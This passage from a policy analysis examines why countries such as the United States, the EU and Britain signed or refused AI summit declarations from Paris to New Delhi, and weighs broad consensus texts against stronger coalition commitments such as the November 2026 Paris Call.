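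India published the text on Saturday 21 February, with the United States among the endorsers. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported 86 countries. *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the state broadcaster's News On AIR, reported 88 countries and organisations. The difference is presumably the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The total later rose to 91, the figure CPPR uses, and the ministry's list now has 92 entries, 90 of them states.

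### Why the United States could sign

Kratsios's speech and the American signature are compatible if "global governance" means international rules or bodies with a say over how states and companies develop or use AI. The declaration creates no such rules or bodies. Its signatories twice promise to respect national sovereignty or national laws, and they label nearly everything voluntary. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) infers that Washington may be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions.

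That cannot be the whole explanation, because the Paris statement was not binding either. One difference is that the Paris signatories reaffirmed their commitment to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Kratsios singled out in New Delhi for its "general atmosphere of fear". India left the dialogue out of its text, so the United States could sign without supporting a process it was publicly attacking.

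Even so, a government has little reason to sign a text that commits it to nothing. Kratsios had advised countries against joining international efforts that are "purely symbolic", and this declaration fits that description. Washington's stronger reason was probably its relationship with India. Relations had been poor in 2025, partly because India was buying discounted Russian oil, and Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, judged that Pax Silica and the joint statement helped renew the two countries' technology ties. Refusing to endorse the host's declaration a day later would have been at odds with that renewal. No source shows that the signature was part of a deal, but the Americans had far more at stake in New Delhi than in Paris.

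The bilateral work has also continued. In June, India said the United States had pledged that India's access to AI would continue after restrictions involving Anthropic, according to *US assures India over AI 'kill switch' as 'Pax Silica' expands* (Seth, 2026). In November, India joined nine other countries in a further pact on minerals, chip design and energy for AI, according to *San Francisco Declaration* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

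The EU signed the same declaration for nearly the opposite reason. The European Commission said in its press release that the endorsement reaffirmed its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". The word "governance" does not appear in the declaration, so neither the EU nor the United States had to give up its position.

Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its complaints in Paris that the text was unclear on global governance and said too little about national security. The New Delhi declaration does not discuss global governance and mentions security only in general terms. Both complaints apply at least as well to the New Delhi text, which strengthens the suspicion that Britain was following Washington in Paris.

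## The arguments for a wider text and for a stronger one

The United States, China, Russia and the EU all signed the New Delhi Declaration, which committed them to almost nothing. In *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary for the Indian think tank Takshashila, Sharma (2026) accepts that including many countries generally means "incessant dilution of language", but thinks it a great sign that rivals endorsed the same text, including Iran and Israel, and Russia and Ukraine. Many other observers think the language was diluted too much to win wider support.

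### The case for keeping the United States in

Supporters of a consensus text, one that every major power can endorse, argue that rules for frontier AI would miss most of what they are supposed to govern if they left out the country with most of the leading developers. Sharma comes close to this argument when he writes that a handful of labs, mostly American, have become "too powerful" and asks what leverage everyone else has left.

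This argument depends on the text containing rules, and a consensus text may contain none. The United States signed the New Delhi Declaration, but its signature brought no American company under a rule. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank CEPA, observed that the declaration creates no hard expectations about testing, disclosure or liability, and that its breadth is "by design".

A signature might keep officials talking until they are ready to agree to more. Konstantinos Komaitis, in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026), calls the declaration "a necessary diplomatic step" because it gives many countries a shared baseline. But the United States has kept talking without signing. It refused to sign the Paris statement, then sent a delegation to New Delhi a year later. In November 2026 its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in a French meeting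 on AI safety, but the United States did not sign the meeting's declaration.

A thin text can also drive participants away. Some European officials told CSIS that the Paris summit had produced so few tangible results that they were considering asking for the summits to end. They preferred to work through the UN and other existing groups.

The remaining argument is that softer wording gives up little, since nobody can enforce a declaration anyway. Komaitis makes a version of this argument, saying that the restraint in New Delhi fits the purpose of these summits, which have aimed at practical results such as Britain's AI safety institute and were never set up to produce binding standards.

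The Seoul summit is the best evidence that specific voluntary commitments can work. AI companies promised there to develop safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will handle dangerous capabilities. CSIS found that many of them had done so by the Paris summit, though no law required it. Some companies had probably planned such documents already, but if they had only said that frameworks were important, outsiders would have had no promise to check.

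Weak wording may even do harm. In *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means for the Future*, Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026) call the New Delhi promises on open-source AI and shared data "merely symbolic" at best. At worst, they argue, small countries will invest in shared resources in good faith and large AI companies will use them for free. They contrast this with recent trade agreements, including American ones with India and Indonesia, which force the parties to change their laws to suit commercial digital services. Governments, including the American one, accept binding terms on technology when they want the result enough.

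### Breadth against depth

Researchers who study treaties describe this choice as a trade-off between breadth and depth. Breadth is how many states join an agreement, or how much of the problem they control. Depth is how far the agreement makes them depart from what they would have done anyway. Usually, the more an agreement requires, the fewer states join.

An example with invented numbers shows how coverage and strength interact. Suppose that the United States has authority over 75 per cent of frontier AI, states willing to sign a strong text have authority over 20 per cent, and states that will sign only an empty text have authority over the remaining 5 per cent. Each text's score is the strength of its commitment, from 0 to 10, multiplied by the share of frontier AI under its signatories' authority.

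| Text | Commitment | Share covered | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, without the United States | 6 | 20% | 1.2 |
| Softened, with the United States | 2 | 95% | 1.9 |
| Very soft, with the United States | 1 | 95% | 0.95 |
| No commitments, everyone signs | 0 | 100% | 0 |

On these numbers, the host should be willing to soften the text considerably. A text with a commitment level above about 1.3 achieves more with the United States signed on than the strong text does without it. Below that level it achieves less, and a text with no commitment achieves nothing, however many countries sign.

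The product leaves out indirect effects, such as contacts between officials or keeping a topic on the agenda. It also assumes that all signatories keep their word equally well, which overstates the value of a signature from a government that signed mainly to please the host.

New Delhi and Paris both belong near the bottom row, though Paris had fewer signatories. This makes it hard to use the two summits as a test.

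The trade-off is more severe for some kinds of agreement than for others. The political scientist Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that it arises when all members must accept the same terms, and that an agreement can be both wide and deep if members take on different obligations. India used something like this form by letting governments sign the declaration without joining the separate initiatives, but it made the initiatives voluntary too. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1998 that an agreement ends up deeper if a few committed states start it and admit others over time than if every state joins at the start.

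### What observers made of the two texts

Safety campaigners and at least one company leader criticized the Paris summit. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI told Transformer that the draft statement was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", CSIS reported. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign, because it found the text vague and unambitious.

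Herbie Bradley, the former AI Safety Institute employee who thought Britain should consider refusing, argued similarly. He told Transformer that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes" and had nothing concrete on technical research or government testing of AI systems. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a think tank, was more positive, calling the planned observatory on AI's energy use an "important step forward", though he too wanted stronger efforts against systemic risks.

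The fact-checking charity Full Fact drew the opposite conclusion about Britain. In *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025), its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, said that the refusal risked "undercutting" the country's "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. The charity described the statement as committing governments to an open, inclusive and ethical approach. That description is generous, and Bradley's reading is closer to the wording. But the charity's reaction shows that refusing to sign even an empty text can do some harm to a government's reputation, because many people will judge the government by whether it signed.

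A wider range of people complained about New Delhi. Amnesty International criticised the summit for not introducing enforceable measures against harmful uses such as biometric surveillance and predictive policing, according to Open Future's *What Delhi revealed about the challenge of AI sovereignty* (2026). Komaitis liked much about the summit but regretted the lack of commitments on safety standards, bias and job losses. Bologa wrote in CEPA that the declaration sets a low bar just as companies and governments are rapidly deploying AI.

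These critics agree that the texts were weak but want very different things in a stronger one. Full Fact wanted bolder action on AI-generated misinformation, which would conflict with Vance's complaint about censorship. Bradley wanted government testing, which the American institute was already doing. A host that wants stronger commitments without losing the United States would therefore do better to seek them on testing than on misinformation.

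### The case for a stronger text

Those who want stronger terms can now point to governments that have asked for them. In September 2026 leaders and ministers from 20 countries, along with the president of the European Commission, published a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain levels of capability. The signatories included Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates as well as European countries.

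However, under the Toronto criteria, a sentence that tells companies what to do is not a commitment by the governments that wrote it, and the statement sets no deadlines. A day later, by which time one more country had joined, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the important absentees. Twenty-one countries are far fewer than the 90 states that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired one of India's working groups, may well be right that most of his supporters would have refused a text that told them what to do, but the call shows that a sizeable minority would accept more.

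Miotti's complaint about Paris rests on another premise, that people can hold a government to a clear promise. The best objection is that a government that needs American chips and cloud services will hesitate to press Washington over a declaration, however clear its wording. Zuzanna Warso of Open Future points out that both the EU and India depend on supply chains that a few American technology companies largely control. Such governments have more leverage over companies that want to sell in their markets, but Bologa observes that few countries are rushing to copy the EU's AI Act.

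Critics of dilution also fear that each weak text becomes the starting point for the next. Bologa describes New Delhi as the culmination of a gradual shift since Bletchley, and the wording of the declarations is consistent with that. Governments planned to identify risk thresholds in Seoul, only noted earlier commitments in Paris, and did not mention risk in New Delhi. But each host also had its own priorities, so it is hard to tell how much of the decline came from precedent.

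Later events suggest that the damage is reversible. When France produced a new declaration in November 2026, the signatories cited the companies' commitments from Seoul and the September call, but not the Paris statement or the New Delhi Declaration. Drafters can evidently bypass weak texts and return to an older one if its terms are usable.

### Whether American absence helps China

China signed both the Paris statement and the New Delhi Declaration, and it also promotes its own governance arrangements. Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. According to CSIS, China announced its own counterpart to the AI safety institutes around the time of the Paris summit.

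China looked better by comparison when the United States refused to sign in Paris. Such a refusal understandably raises the worry that China will gain influence, but there is little sign that it did. The host drafts the text, and a declaration with few commitments gives signatories little to use against others.

China's name is missing from three of the stronger texts, the Seoul ministers' statement, the September call and the November declaration. So far, coalitions that went ahead without the United States have usually lacked China too.

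The worry is more serious at the UN, where China has a seat regardless of what the United States does. If American officials stay away from talks there or only attack them, Chinese proposals will face less opposition. But a summit host cannot fix this by weakening its own declaration. In New Delhi, Kratsios attacked the UN's AI dialogue the day before India published a declaration that the United States had signed.

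### The Paris Call

France's November declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, is the nearest thing to a test of a coalition of the willing, in which a smaller group agrees on stronger terms without waiting for the rest. President Macron gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, many of them by video. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies.

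The Paris Call did not need weaker wording to gain more countries. The Canadian copy mentions an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The host's copy, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds "verification", as does the Dutch copy, which lists more countries.

The Paris Call does much better than either summit text on two of the four tests, risks and verbs. The signatories name the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Developers commit to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments commit to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers.

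The Paris Call fails the other two tests because none of these tasks has a date and the signatories arranged no meeting or report to check progress. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, also found no shared limits on risk and reported that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

Some of the commitments have broad exceptions. Developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which means little in a country that has no such standards.

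Still, the list of companies is a partial answer to the argument that rules without the United States would not cover the AI they are meant to govern. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed although their government did not, so the Paris Call covers a much larger share of frontier AI than its nine signatory countries account for. Google and Meta did not sign. The companies that signed can also drop their promises, and no signatory government has Washington's authority over them.

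Britain had made the same choice as the United States in both Paris and New Delhi, but this time, under a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, it signed without the United States. The text covered security at length, as British ministers had wanted in 2025, which makes their stated reasons for refusing the Paris statement somewhat more believable.

Signing the September call or the Paris Call does not seem to have damaged any state's relations with Washington. By 16 November, a week after the Paris Call, the United States and nine other states had signed the San Francisco Declaration, the November pact that India joined (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). Five of those nine had recently signed a call that the United States had not. Britain and Japan had signed the Paris Call, and Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had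 signed the September call.

### Talks outside the summits

The United States and China have meanwhile begun to discuss AI directly. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with an exchange in November, and to open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after the administration's preferred name for AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the visit brought no major breakthroughs and that the Chinese statement had few details.

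Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad.

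These talks weaken the claim that a host must win an American signature to keep Washington engaged. The two governments talk about incidents and weapons because each has reason to fear the other's systems, and there is no sign that their shared signature in New Delhi contributed to the talks. Other countries, though, cannot take part in bilateral talks, so for them the talks are a poor substitute for a summit.

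The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance does include them. The General Assembly created it together with an independent scientific panel, and Komaitis expected it to debate whether global norms should be voluntary, binding or a mix of both. Writing for DFRLab, he called New Delhi's omission of both bodies "particularly striking", since the UN intends them to be its main venues for AI governance. The dialogue still held its first meeting in Geneva in July 2026.
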